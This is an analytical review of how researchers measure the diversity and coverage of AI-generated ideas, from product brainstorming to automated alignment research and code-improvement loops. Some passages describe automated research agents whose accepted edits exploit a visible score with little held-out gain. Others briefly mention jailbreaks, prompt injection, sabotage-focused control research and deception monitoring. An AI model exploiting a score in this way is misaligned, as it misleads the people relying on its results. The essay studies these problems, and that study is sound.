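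The definition of "the same idea" matters much more. If only half of the raters have to agree, those 290 ideas contain 252 unique ones, and the formula gives a total of about 1,000. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas into broad categories, such as travel, and found 88 of an estimated 103. The 290 ideas therefore include about an eighth of the ideas this source could produce but 85% of its categories, so anyone who reports that a pool is nearly exhausted has to specify whether they mean ideas or categories.

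Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, gave GPT-4 essentially the same brief and used the same kind of estimate. They ran five sessions with each of two prompts, and each session produced about 1,200 ideas. The plain prompt asked for ideas. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for a list of short titles, then for changes to make them bolder and more different, and then for descriptions. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, 13.8% of ideas from the plain prompt were repeats, compared with 11.7% from the chain-of-thought prompt. The estimated totals are about 3,700 and 4,700, so a difference of two percentage points in repeats changes the estimate by about 1,000 ideas.

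Both totals are higher than the students' 2,100, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4 has the wider range, because human raters identified the students' repeats, while GPT-4's were identified by a cosine similarity threshold. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion had a similarity of 0.74, so they count as two ideas under the 0.8 threshold, although Meincke and colleagues describe them as almost identical. The model also had all its earlier ideas in view, so its draws were not independent. When Meincke and colleagues compared pools of 100 on one scale, the students' ideas were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.243, against 0.377 for the plain prompt and 0.255 for chain of thought.

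Meincke and colleagues also measured how close each new idea was to the most similar earlier idea. Chain of thought, the better prompt, kept new ideas further from earlier ones until about 750 ideas, after which the two prompts' results were indistinguishable.

### Getting closer to human ideas

The studies above measure a pool's growth only against the pool itself. Terwiesch and colleagues instead used 200 of the student product ideas as a fixed reference and measured the distance from each to the nearest idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 without levelling off. The distance for the human idea that was hardest to match fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

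GPT-4o did this even though its ideas were less diverse on average than the students', with a mean pairwise distance of 0.679 against 0.773. Writing style probably explains little of such a gap. In a test on ideas from the older GPT-4, a second model rewrote the human and AI ideas in one standard style, and 80% to 90% of the difference remained.

A source's coverage can grow as it generates more ideas, even if their diversity stays low. The average distance between ideas depends on what the source usually writes, so generating more ideas in the same proportions leaves it about the same. Coverage depends on the best match for each target, which can be a rare idea that only appears in a larger pool. Suppose a source puts 90% of its ideas into one family of methods and 1% into each of ten others. If ideas in the same family have distance 0 and all other pairs have distance 1, the average distance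 is about 0.19 whether the pool has 100 ideas or 10,000. But ten ideas include about two of the eleven families, a hundred include about seven, and five hundred include nearly all of them.

This is also why coverage can keep improving after the count of non-duplicates has levelled off, as it largely had for the 2024 system that kept about 200 of its 4,000 ideas per topic. A new idea with a similarity of 0.85 to an old one adds nothing to the count, but it may lie slightly closer to some human idea and so improve coverage. The reverse can happen too. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write as outlandish characters, including a time traveller and a sentient cloud. On a two-dimensional map, the resulting ideas lay further from the human ideas but still clustered, in areas where people had proposed little. Such ideas can add to the count without bringing the pool closer to the reference set.

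The average distance has not levelled off, but coverage is still far from complete. A distance of 0.478 means a similarity of about 0.52. In Meincke and colleagues' examples, which use the same encoder, a wristband that charges a phone and a belt for carrying keys have a similarity of 0.55. So the closest of 1,000 AI ideas to a typical human idea is about as similar to it as those two products are to each other. If every tenfold increase in the pool kept cutting the distance by 0.068, the average would reach the 0.8 similarity threshold only after more than ten million ideas, though an extrapolation that long is unreliable. Terwiesch and colleagues describe the pool as approaching human-level coverage. Checking this would require the same distances for a second group of students, which the study doesn't report.

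The human ideas that AI has trouble generating may also be worth less, at least as products. In an earlier part of the study, the further a student's idea was from its nearest GPT-4 idea, the less willing people were to buy it, although distance explained only 8% of the variation. Kornish and Ulrich found a similar pattern in four of their five sets of human ideas, where ideas that closely resembled more of the others tended to get higher ratings. Popularity is a sensible measure for dormitory products but a poor guide for research, where a direction that few people find appealing can still be correct.

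### Changing the process instead

Generating more ideas means drawing more from the same source. Several studies instead changed how the ideas were generated, but each used a different metric, so their effect sizes can't be compared.

| Change | What the metric counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random student personas (Terwiesch and colleagues) | average distance between 100 product ideas | 0.679 → 0.757 |
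| Seven agents in a discussion instead of three (Chen, Tong and colleagues) | Vendi score divided by the number of agents | 1.03 → 0.47 |
| Different sets of papers to read (Wang and colleagues) | average distance between 50 research ideas on a topic | up 10.2–18.1% for four of five methods |
| Training on proposal writing (Kargupta and colleagues) | effective number of research paradigms, divided by seven | 0.738 → 0.943 |

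In the product study, having GPT-4o write as a different student in each session, such as a nursing student on night shifts, brought the diversity of its ideas close to the human figure of 0.773. Giving each session a random design constraint, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope, raised diversity to 0.735, while giving it an unrelated random Shakespeare sonnet raised diversity only to 0.686. Asking the model twice to make each idea bolder lowered diversity to 0.575, and many of the revised ideas added a scent to the product.

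Separate sessions that each produced a single idea did worst, at 0.452. Without a list of its earlier ideas, the model probably starts with one of its most common ideas every time. In a sample of about 1,200 GPT-4 ideas, Meincke and colleagues found a collapsible laundry hamper 30 times, and they note that such common ideas often come early in a response. The ecological estimators assume independent draws, which separate sessions provide, but separate sessions also produce the most repetition, so an estimate from one way of prompting shouldn't be applied to another.

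Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave a diversity score of 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. The best of the four models scored 0.756 alone, so most of the benefit of mixing was not having to know which model to pick.

**Group size and communication.** In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. This ratio is misleading because each set-up produced 50 proposals per topic, however many agents discussed each one. The undivided scores were about 3.1 and 3.3, so the larger groups were slightly broader in total, and the ratio fell mainly because the number of agents more than doubled. A separate analysis of each topic ruled out the possibility that the topics had run out of ideas. Adding four agents to a discussion seems to be a poor way to increase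 breadth, but this comparison doesn't show what seven agents would produce if they worked separately.

How the agents communicated made more difference. Densely connected groups converged sooner. Groups playing early-career researchers with no one in charge had a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored higher for quality, however (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Seniority alone doesn't explain the difference in diversity, because agents playing senior researchers produced more diverse proposals than junior ones when they talked as equals. Ideas spread out over the rounds of a single discussion, but separate groups ended up with similar proposals.

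In Wang and colleagues' study, reading papers first made the model's pooled ideas more diverse, but this depended on giving it sets of papers that really differed. The one method of choosing papers that didn't help followed chains of citations through time. Its sets were the most alike, and its pooled ideas were 0.8% less diverse than ideas written without reading. Across topics and methods, sets that differed more went with more diverse ideas (a correlation of 0.50).

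A longer reading list may add little. The researchers removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's word-by-word predictions for the same idea changed. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts, from motivation to validation plan. Position also mattered. After the researchers shuffled the list, the first paper still had 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

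The benefit of reading also seems to be disappearing. With models from 2025, ideas written after reading were on average 0.015 more diverse than ideas written without it. With the 2026 releases from the same four model families, they were 0.015 less diverse. This changed because the newer models' ideas were more varied without reading, not because reading had become more restrictive.

The gain from training in *Night Science* is equivalent to going from 5.2 to 6.6 equally used research paradigms, out of seven. The reward scored each finished proposal separately, not variety across proposals, so the extra breadth was a by-product. Also rewarding intermediate exploratory steps made the result narrower, at 0.853. Much of the gain probably came from training the model to work in several steps, since a version trained without the adjustable levels of creativity reached 0.888. On contribution types,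 where the gain was smaller, the trained model still scored slightly below untrained GPT-4.1 (0.425 against 0.439).

GPT-5.4-mini assigned these labels, like the others in that study, and they are used to measure how evenly the proposals fill seven broad categories. Each proposal answered a different grant title, so the trained model varies its approach more from one problem to the next, but the experiment didn't test whether it would take longer to run out of ideas on a single problem.

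## How widely do AI agents search when they also run the experiments?

An automated researcher may narrow its search because it has learned which methods fail. It may also narrow its search because it is over-exploiting one kind of method that raises the score without fixing the problem the score is meant to measure.

To help tell them apart, researchers can make agents use the neglected methods and see whether the results get worse, and they can test the winning method on data that had no influence on the search.

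An agent can over-exploit a method without cheating. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain random error, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. An agent that then writes ten variations on the top-scoring method is building on one that ranked first by chance.

### Entropy in a sliding window

Normalised entropy measures how evenly ideas fill a set of categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. Calculating it over a whole run can hide a change of direction. Suppose a team tries 200 methods. The first hundred are spread evenly over eight families, and the second hundred all belong to one of those families. The normalised entropy of the whole run is 0.74, the same as if the team had used that overall mix from start to finish.

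Entropy calculated over a sliding window distinguishes the two teams. The window covers a fixed number of consecutive methods and moves along one method at a time. The first team's entropy starts near 1 and drops to 0, while the second team's stays near 0.7.

Short windows underestimate entropy. If a source uses eight families equally often, its true entropy is 3 bits, but windows of 11 methods average about 2.5 bits because a few families are usually missing by chance. Windows of 41 methods average about 2.9 bits. Longer windows reduce this error but blur sudden changes.

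### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned a team of five automated researchers to each of ten alignment failures, and the teams proposed 1,601 methods in total. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and a Claude Opus 4.8 agent also drew up seven to ten method families per failure from the literature. The windows covered 41 methods.

Normalised entropy, averaged over the ten teams, stayed near 0.5 with a slight downward drift ("roughly flat" in the paper's main text). But an appendix shows that most individual teams settled on a single mechanism part-way through, while those working on privacy violations, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) kept exploring to the end.

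These descriptions are hard to reconcile if "settled" means that a team used only one family of methods. If seven teams had each ended with one family, the average could not exceed 0.3, even if the other three spread their methods perfectly evenly. Many of the seven must have kept some variety or narrowed only for a time.

The paper also gives much more extreme figures. For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), 98% of the methods used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. If there were eight families of methods and one contained 98% of the methods, normalised entropy would be at most 0.07.

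But the 98% and 95% figures come from sorting by training method, while the entropy is calculated over method families specific to each failure. The sycophancy methods differed in other ways, such as whether they also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal states in a chosen direction (74% did). The same team can therefore look uniform under one taxonomy and fairly varied under another.

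Agents did sometimes switch methods. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests) and on concealing uncertainty, they moved from fine-tuning on example answers to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once preference optimisation performed better. Entropy can rise briefly during a switch because the window contains both the old and new methods.

### Were the neglected methods worse?

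For sycophancy, the agents seem to have had good reason to concentrate their search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the search with some methods forbidden. They measured success by how far the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

| Methods allowed | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
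| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything within the rules | 26.4% |

The team that closed 4.5% proposed more methods than any other, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain its result. Each row is a single run, but the difference between 4.5% and 18.7% is large.

In another pair of runs, agents could train a method only if a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. For power seeking, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 42 to 66, and its benchmark score was about the same as without the filter. The more novel method was far safer when the researchers tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and rates the response. The original search had apparently missed a better approach because nothing in its score favoured that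 approach.

Applied to sycophancy, the same filter raised the winner's novelty from 39 to 64 and improved its benchmark score, but in the audit it was less safe than the ordinary winner and barely safer than the untrained model. Requiring novelty helped in the other case but seems to have encouraged overfitting in this one. Each case was run once, and the paper does not report how many method families the runs used. A surprising method can belong to a familiar family, so these runs are better evidence about novelty than about breadth.

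### Does a wider search perform better?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no correlation between breadth and performance. Their main evidence was that average entropy stayed roughly flat while each team's best score so far kept rising. This evidence is weak because a best-so-far score cannot fall, whether or not breadth helps.

They also found that teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, when the search was slightly more diverse. That doesn't show that diversity caused the early gains. Even a team that drew 160 methods at random, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and learned nothing along the way would reach about 98% of its final best score after 40 methods.

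An experiment on jailbreaks is more informative because the researchers controlled how varied the agents' starting ideas were. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could abandon it after a fair try.

The different ideas widened the search at first. In windows of 11 methods, entropy started at 1.9 bits for teams with different ideas and 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, equivalent to using 3.7 families equally rather than 2.8. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of a window in which 10 of the 11 methods come from one family. The teams without human ideas finished with slightly higher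 scores, but the differences were too small to separate the three kinds of team.

On seven of the failures, the researchers also compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 in which the agent chose its own direction, and again found similar performance. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that giving agents different starting directions helped on another alignment task. A good starting direction may matter less when every agent can already read about strong methods in the literature.

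These experiments don't test a team that stays broad, because the diverse teams lost most of their extra breadth almost immediately. This may have happened because all five agents could see the same leaderboard. Removing the shared forum and leaderboard might keep the agents' searches more varied, but it may also reduce performance. On sycophancy, a run without them closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the full system, though repeated runs vary by more than that difference.

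### Different lines of code, the same kind of change

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer case of over-exploitation in loops like *autoresearch*, which keep only the code edits that improve a score. The study used four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, improving its mathematical reasoning, and rewriting the prompts for a question-answering system. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed most of the edits.

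They measured diversity in three main ways. The first is textual variety, the average difference in characters between the last 20 accepted edits. The second is the number of semantic clusters, which are groups of edits whose one-sentence descriptions have similar embeddings. Only clusters with a recent addition count. The third is the entropy of the last 20 accepted edits across nine mechanism categories, such as optimiser, architecture and data. They built these categories from other systems' logs before running their own experiments.

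Textual variety stayed flat over 500 iterations while the number of active semantic clusters fell by 50% to 70%. In the instruction task, entropy across nine mechanism categories fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats between iterations 30 and 300 (about 0.80 to 0.54 when normalised). In the training task, 74% of accepted edits by iteration 200 changed the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. One edit lengthened the warm-up period from 200 steps to 240, and a later one cut it to 220. A measure of textual variety counts these as different edits because they change different lines or numbers.

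The choice of categories doesn't explain the drop. Entropy fell similarly with human labels, from 1.72 to 1.21 nats, and also fell when the researchers regrouped finer categories at random. However, the windows contain only accepted edits. Small adjustments pass the acceptance test more reliably than ambitious changes, so accepted edits can grow more alike even if the agent's proposals stay varied.

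The average team in the alignment study had an entropy near 0.5 throughout, so 0.54 would not look like a collapse there. The values aren't directly comparable because the two studies use different categories and windows. No fixed level of entropy therefore marks a search as too narrow, and a fall within one run is easier to interpret than a single value.

### How much of the gain was real?

By iteration 300, the score the agent could see had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as scores on held-out tests of the same ability. Some loss is normal when the test changes, so He and colleagues checked how much of each edit's gain carried over. On average, 93% of the gain carried over for 12 edits already known to be good, compared with 11% for eight edits designed only to exploit the score.

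They also ran a loop that picked edits at random from a list the model had written at the start, and a loop with their own remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS). Multiplying each visible gain by the share that carried over gives the held-out gain:

| Task | Ordinary loop: visible → held-out | Random edits: visible → held-out | DAPS: visible → held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (reduction in loss) | 0.142 → 0.058 | 0.073 → 0.057 | 0.139 → 0.108 |
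| Instructions (percentage points) | 8.9 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 3.3 | 8.8 → 7.0 |
| Reasoning (percentage points) | 11.7 → 4.4 | 5.6 → 4.1 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| Prompts (percentage points) | 9.4 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 4.0 | 9.3 → 7.6 |

The ordinary loop gained about twice as much as random edits on the visible score but only slightly more on the held-out tests. Most of the extra gain from reacting to results therefore didn't carry over to the held-out tests. The loop still improved the model, but by much less than the gain in its visible score suggested.

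One part of DAPS, coverage reweighting, steers the search toward less-tried categories of edits. The agent drafts eight candidate edits, and the system weights each in inverse proportion to its category's share of recent edits. When this part was used alone, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 44% to 58%, averaged over the tasks. The number of active clusters fell by 46% instead of 68%, and the visible gain was less than 1% smaller.

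This is the best evidence in these studies that narrowness itself causes some overfitting, because the reweighting used no information from the held-out tests. But narrowness is not the only cause, because when the researchers ran the ordinary loop and kept the version that did best on periodic held-out checks, 62% of the gain carried over even though the number of clusters still fell by 66%.

The full system also rejects edits that resemble recent ones and returns to an earlier version when the visible and held-out scores diverge. With all three parts, 79% of the gain in visible scores carried over to the held-out scores. Because the third part uses the held-out scores, the fairer figure is 74%, measured on a further set of tests that no part of the system used.

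He and colleagues explain the narrowing by three pressures. A model initially favours certain kinds of edit, small adjustments are more likely to pass, and the model imitates the accepted edits it sees in its history. The explanation correctly predicted that making the model's output more random would help little and that a longer run would narrow further. In one run of 1,000 iterations, entropy fell to 0.94 nats and only 31% of the gain carried over. But the explanation wrongly predicted that reweighting would preserve more variety than rejecting near-copies. The number of clusters fell by 46% with reweighting alone and by 39% with rejection alone.

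### Searches that widen again

Agents' searches can narrow and then widen again. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Entropy over the configurations they tried was about 2.8 after 400 experiments, fell to 0.8 by 800 and rose to 3.8 by 1,800. The agents' prompts included diversity budgets that periodically pushed them to explore again.

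Li defines this entropy over all experiments so far, but the reported values must come from something closer to a sliding window. A cumulative entropy of 2.8 after 400 experiments could not fall below 1.4 after 800, even if the next 400 were identical.

The two agents' choices also became more alike. After the second agent joined, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their choices peaked at 0.48 (0.69 would mean no overlap), then fell to about 0.13 as both followed the shared leaderboard. These figures are rough because Li could reliably attribute only 22% of the experiments to a particular agent.

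Both agents converged on V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video that turns each clip into features for the collision detector. All of the top 100 experiments used it, while 92% of the bottom 100 used features from an image model, so the agents seem to have narrowed their search by learning what worked. But a different model did best on a second set of dashcam videos. Li tested random configurations on those videos rather than running the agents again, so the result shows that the best choice depends on the data, but not that the agents would have switched. Li also has no comparison run without diversity budgets, so it is unclear whether the renewed exploration was worth the resources it used.

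Counting configurations also overstates how varied the experiments were, because bugs silently misconfigured about 8,975 of them. Until one bug was fixed, for example, every experiment combined its video frames by simple averaging, whatever method the agent had specified. Two configurations that differed only in that setting therefore counted as different but ran the same program.

### More accurate scores can narrow a search further

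A more accurate score does not necessarily reduce over-exploitation. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, tested this while training a model to propose improvements to software. They used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and took the reward from a second model that predicted how useful each idea would be. They compared three versions of this second model, which picked the better of two ideas 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common method family's share of the ideas rose with accuracy, from 49.1% to 58.8% to 62.5%.

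During training, predicted rewards rose on the training task but fell slightly on other tasks, which is some evidence against explaining the narrowing as learning. It could still be learning, since a more accurate judge has better grounds for favouring a family. The change was again harder to see in the wording of the ideas, where measures moved by only 2% to 8%, compared with 18% to 29% for measures of method diversity. Here the narrowing is also part of the model itself, so starting a fresh session would not undo it.

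Zou and colleagues then reduced the reward for ideas from families that usually score well, except for the best idea from each family in every batch. In tests on a commercial recommendation system, the chance that a single proposed idea worked rose from 68% to 69%, while the chance that at least one of three worked rose from 79% to 83%. Greater variety should help mainly when several ideas are tried, so the results fit that explanation, though the gain is small.

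### When did narrow searches generalise?

| Search | Change in breadth | Result on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teams, three to five benchmarks each | most narrowed | better than the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks |
| Alignment teams, one benchmark each | not reported | almost no overall gain |
| Ordinary code loop | clusters fell 68% | 44% of the gain carried over |
| Code loop with coverage reweighting | clusters fell 46% | 58% carried over |
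| Training an idea generator | largest family grew | no gain on other tasks |

The two studies set different standards, so their results don't clearly show that the alignment teams narrowed their search because they were learning while the code loops narrowed theirs through over-exploitation. In the alignment study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner test whether the winning method beats the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The ordinary code loops would pass that test too, since they improved on all eight of their held-out measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't report what share of the gain carried over, and their held-out benchmarks are designed to test the same underlying fault as the visible ones, which makes success easier.

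The range of benchmarks in the score seems to matter at least as much as how widely the agents search. In the main alignment runs, the score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. When a team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) optimised just one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related ones. Three teams that each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. With several varied benchmarks, a team can concentrate on one family of methods with less risk of exploiting the quirks of a single test.

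Even then, the highest scores may partly reflect over-exploitation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard, using a ten-point scale on which lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so safety did not measurably improve between the middle and the top of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly safer than the middle method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Four methods for each of the two failures are too few to show whether safety gains level off as leaderboard scores rise.

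## How can AI output be mapped onto a field's research agendas?

The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied could try a wide range of methods, but people had chosen the ten alignment failures they worked on. A team of agents could try every known family of methods against sycophancy and still leave out most of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Measuring coverage of the whole field requires a list of its research agendas, and alignment has a fairly detailed one.

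### A list of about 70 agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of work, up to 30 November 2025, into about 70 agendas. In one of them, control, researchers look for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage that work. In another, chain-of-thought monitoring, they check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception.

For its review, Arb Research collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two discussion sites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. A language model filtered about 3,300 candidate links and suggested an agenda for each. The model left systematic gaps, so the team re-sorted the links by hand and added many others. The finished review has about 800 links.

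The review's team started from the previous year's agendas and changed them as it read. It also had an AI system try to build the taxonomy from the papers, but the results were not very good, according to the review's *Methodology* page. No single rule decides what counts as an agenda, and work can be grouped because it uses similar methods, has similar aims, or comes from people who collaborate. Anthropic's research on circuits inside models is one coordinated programme, while "iterative alignment" (adjusting models until their outputs improve) has no leader and involves most of the industry.

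For many agendas, the review records the theory of change (how the work is supposed to make AI safer), the target case (how difficult alignment is assumed to be), and the number of full-time staff.

| Recorded in the review | Unlearning | Control | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim or theory of change | erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model | get useful work from a model that may be hostile | catch bad intentions in the reasoning before they cause harm |
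| Target case | pessimistic | worst case | not given |
| Estimated full-time staff | 10–50 | 5–50 | 10–100 |
| Outputs listed | 18 | 22 | 17 |

These attributes allow comparisons that a count of agendas does not. The review also links agendas to the problems they might solve. Its *Orthodox Problems* page lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values but only six for the difficulty of keeping an AI system willing to accept correction or shutdown. A pool of AI ideas could miss all six and still cover 64 of the 70 agendas (91%).

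Arb Research acknowledges that its team members are not specialists in most of the agendas on the list and spent about two hours on each entry. They warn that a paper's absence is weak evidence about its relevance, and that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write up as a paper. They organised the list as a tree, though they admit that people and papers belong on several branches. For example, a paper on the "persona features" behind a model's misbehaviour appears under both character training and emergent misalignment (the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow bad habit).

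Some entries also contain errors. A reader from AE Studio commented that the three papers listed in the company's entry had real links but invented titles. The review lists the same paper on inoculation prompting under two agendas, with different authors each time. Anyone using the list as a reference space should check the entries first, especially before giving them to a model as examples of each agenda.

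### Where another classification draws the lines

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. The model assigned each paper to exactly one class based on its title and abstract. Silva argues that the usual definition of safety leaves out harms to Black people, and calls the paper's own definitions the main design decision in the analysis.

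The same idea can count as alignment on one list but not on the other. If a model proposes a way to stop chatbots from repeating people's private data, Silva's definitions would place the idea under ethics, because they treat privacy loss as an ethics issue. Arb Research's list would include it, because it gives memorised private data as one target of unlearning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also count privacy violations as an alignment failure. Silva includes misuse, such as help with biological weapons, in safety, while Arb Research mostly leaves it out.

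The two datasets also draw on different sources. Silva counts only papers from the main tracks of conferences, which excludes theoretical work that appears only on the Alignment Forum. If AI systems rarely propose such work, their output will look closer to the human distribution in Silva's data than to the one in Arb Research's.

Automatic methods produce still other categories. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) grouped terms that appear together in papers and found four clusters, including one on controlling agents safely in uncertain environments and one containing methods such as support vector machines. These clusters are too broad to separate control from chain-of-thought monitoring. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a much finer taxonomy of deep learning, with 3,035 nodes. They used it to steer models towards ideas from published human papers, not to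 measure which parts of the field models choose. A pool of a few hundred ideas, whether written by people or models, would leave most of the nodes empty.

### What existing studies have mapped

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no study that had mapped AI-written alignment ideas onto a field-wide list of agendas.

*IdeaTaste* is the nearest precedent because it tags AI proposals and human papers in the same way, but its four research areas don't include alignment. It also shows that AI proposals can cover the same directions as human papers without containing the same ideas. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given topics and could read earlier proposals, its pool covered about twice as much of the human work, measured by combinations of task and method, as it did without them. But its score for matching the content of human papers hardly changed, at 1.83% with them and 1.67% without.

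Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected AI-written safety proposals for *TASTE* to test whether models can judge them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions, many of which the researchers had derived from 93 human proposals. Sorting the AI-written proposals into agendas would therefore mostly show which topics the humans had picked. A useful mapping needs proposals whose topics the model chose.

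### A procedure for mapping ideas

The first step is to freeze the list of agendas before anyone sees the AI ideas. Otherwise researchers could, even by accident, merge or split agendas in ways that favour one pool of ideas. The frozen list should define each agenda and include rules for borderline cases. It also needs a date, because Arb Research changed the top level of its taxonomy between 2024 and 2025 and regards the current version as specific to its year.

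The human ideas should come from after that date, because Arb Research shaped its agendas around the papers in the review, and those papers will fit the list better than new ideas from any source. *IdeaTaste* avoids this problem in part by comparing AI proposals with papers from the following year. The human and AI ideas should use the same format, and the prompt should ask for an alignment idea without suggesting a topic or giving examples from only a few agendas.

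Each idea can have several labels or "none of these". A single compulsory label hides overlap, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found with its eight categories. Papers on sycophancy and persuasion ended up in alignment and several other categories, so the study had to report them separately. But extra labels also raise coverage, as they did in *IdeaTaste*. Dividing each idea's weight among its labels is one solution, so that an idea with three labels adds a third to each. An agenda also needs a minimum total weight, such as one, to count as covered, so that a passing mention isn't enough.

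An idea labeled "none of these" may lie outside alignment, be too vague to place, or belong to an agenda missing from the list, so someone has to read these ideas. They may be new directions, but they may also be weaker. In *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below human papers on a 100-point scale of expected success, and those that matched none scored 26 points below.

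Labellers should not know who wrote each idea. Removing the names isn't enough, because reviewers in *IdeaTaste* identified AI proposals as AI-written in 86% of reviews (and mistook human papers for AI-written ones in 39%). Rewriting the human and AI ideas in one style, as Si and colleagues did, should help. The study should also report agreement between independent labellers (kappa) separately for human and AI ideas.

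The last step is to compare the share of ideas that falls under each agenda, which requires large pools. If a source used 70 agendas equally often, two pools of 700 ideas from that source would still have an average total variation distance of about 0.18. With 10,000 ideas in each pool, the average would be about 0.05. Empty agendas are also hard to interpret. If one in a thousand of a source's ideas falls under an agenda, a pool of 700 has about an even chance of containing none of them. With small pools, it would be better to compare a few broad branches of the tree and treat individual agendas as leads to follow up.

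### Three denominators

A coverage score is a fraction, and its denominator depends on how much each agenda counts. If $w_a$ is the weight of agenda $a$, with all weights adding up to 1, and $r_a$ is 1 when the pool reaches the agenda and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_a w_a r_a.$$

The weights can be equal, or proportional to either current human effort or judged importance. The agendas and numbers in the following example are invented. An AI pool of 100 ideas reaches three of six agendas.

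| Invented agenda | AI ideas | Human staff | Importance points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 50 | 120 | 10 |
| Red-teaming | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Reasoning monitors | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Data filtering | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Theory of agents | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 |

| Denominator | Coverage | Total variation distance from the weights |
|---|---|---|
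| Every agenda equal | 3/6 = 50% | 0.50 |
| Human effort | 186/200 = 93% | 0.17 |
| Judged importance | 35/100 = 35% | 0.65 |

So the same 100 ideas cover nearly all of what people currently work on but only about a third of what the invented judges consider important. All three figures are correct, but reporting only one would be misleading.

With equal weights, coverage is the share of listed agendas that the pool reaches, so it depends heavily on how finely the list divides the field. If the list split post-training into four agendas and the pool reached them all, coverage would rise from 50% to 67% without any new ideas. The other two scores would stay the same if the four agendas shared post-training's original weight.

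Weighting by effort helps test whether AI could take over the work people do now. It is a poor way to find neglected directions, because an agenda with almost no staff barely affects the score. The data are also rough. Arb Research's staff ranges are so wide that chain-of-thought monitoring could have anywhere from a fifth to twenty times the weight of control. Character training and model specifications have no estimate.

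Counting papers instead of staff would fill those gaps but can reverse the ranking of agendas. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense", and the review's website lists 18 papers for its two parts. For red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their faults, Arb estimates 100 or more people, but the website lists 57 outputs. The result also depends on whose work is counted. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, company papers on safety and reliability are concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, with little on risks after deployment.

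*Expert Survey* (2025) could supply weights for the importance of each research area. In it, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI safety and security research on importance and tractability. The survey's "promise" score, which can reach 25, is the product of the two ratings. An area rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability scores 5, below an area rated 3 and 4, which scores 12. The choice between importance and promise matters most for eight areas that the experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Importance alone seems the better weight here, because a judgement about what a human team could do with that budget may not hold for AI agents.

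The survey's 105 areas don't correspond one-to-one with the review's agendas, so someone would have to match them. The survey's top-ranked area is forecasting AI capabilities, but Arb Research leaves out general capability tests, so some of the highest-rated areas might have no matching agenda.

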